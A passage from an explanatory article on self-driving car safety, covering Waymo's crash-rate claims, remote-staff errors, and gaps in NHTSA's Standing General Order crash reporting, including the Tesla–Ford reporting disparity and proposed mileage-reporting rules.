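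That benefit could disappear if robotaxis add enough traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this figure is miscalculated and too low. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may not remove any car journey, and the extra miles add some risk.

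Errors by remote staff are harder to measure. Waymo's crash rate includes collisions that result from a remote agent's wrong answer, but it leaves out incidents without a collision, such as when the Austin car illegally passed a school bus or when cars delayed emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. The federal crash data also put remote driving and remote assistance in one category, so researchers can't tell how often either contributes to crashes.

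### The gaps in US crash reporting

Most of this research depends on the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for defects. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from its data alone.

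NHTSA's crash reporting rules differ by level. For Level 2, companies must report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For higher levels, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and many with only minor damage. Comparing the number of Level 2 and Level 4 reports therefore doesn't show which level crashes more. Comparing years can also mislead, because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

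At Level 2, the bigger problem is that manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35 and nine manufacturers fewer than 10 each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's system did not even transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators contacted the company.

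Tesla's large total therefore doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous. Differences in the number of cars, how much people use the systems and how well the systems work may explain part of the gap, but the NTSB considers it too large for those reasons alone. It concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. Under the order, a manufacturer that is poor at detecting crashes ends up with a better-looking record.

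Level 4 crash reports can mislead in other ways. Jang found that Waymo records "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because a robotaxi with a damaged sensor may need a tow truck after a minor bump. Only the automated vehicle needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed it in 159.

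The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes. IIHS has asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage in a standard form. The agency is planning a permanent rule to replace the order. The law firm Honigman reports that the rule may require both mileage and the number of vehicles in use. With that information, independent researchers could calculate crash rates for every company that has to report.
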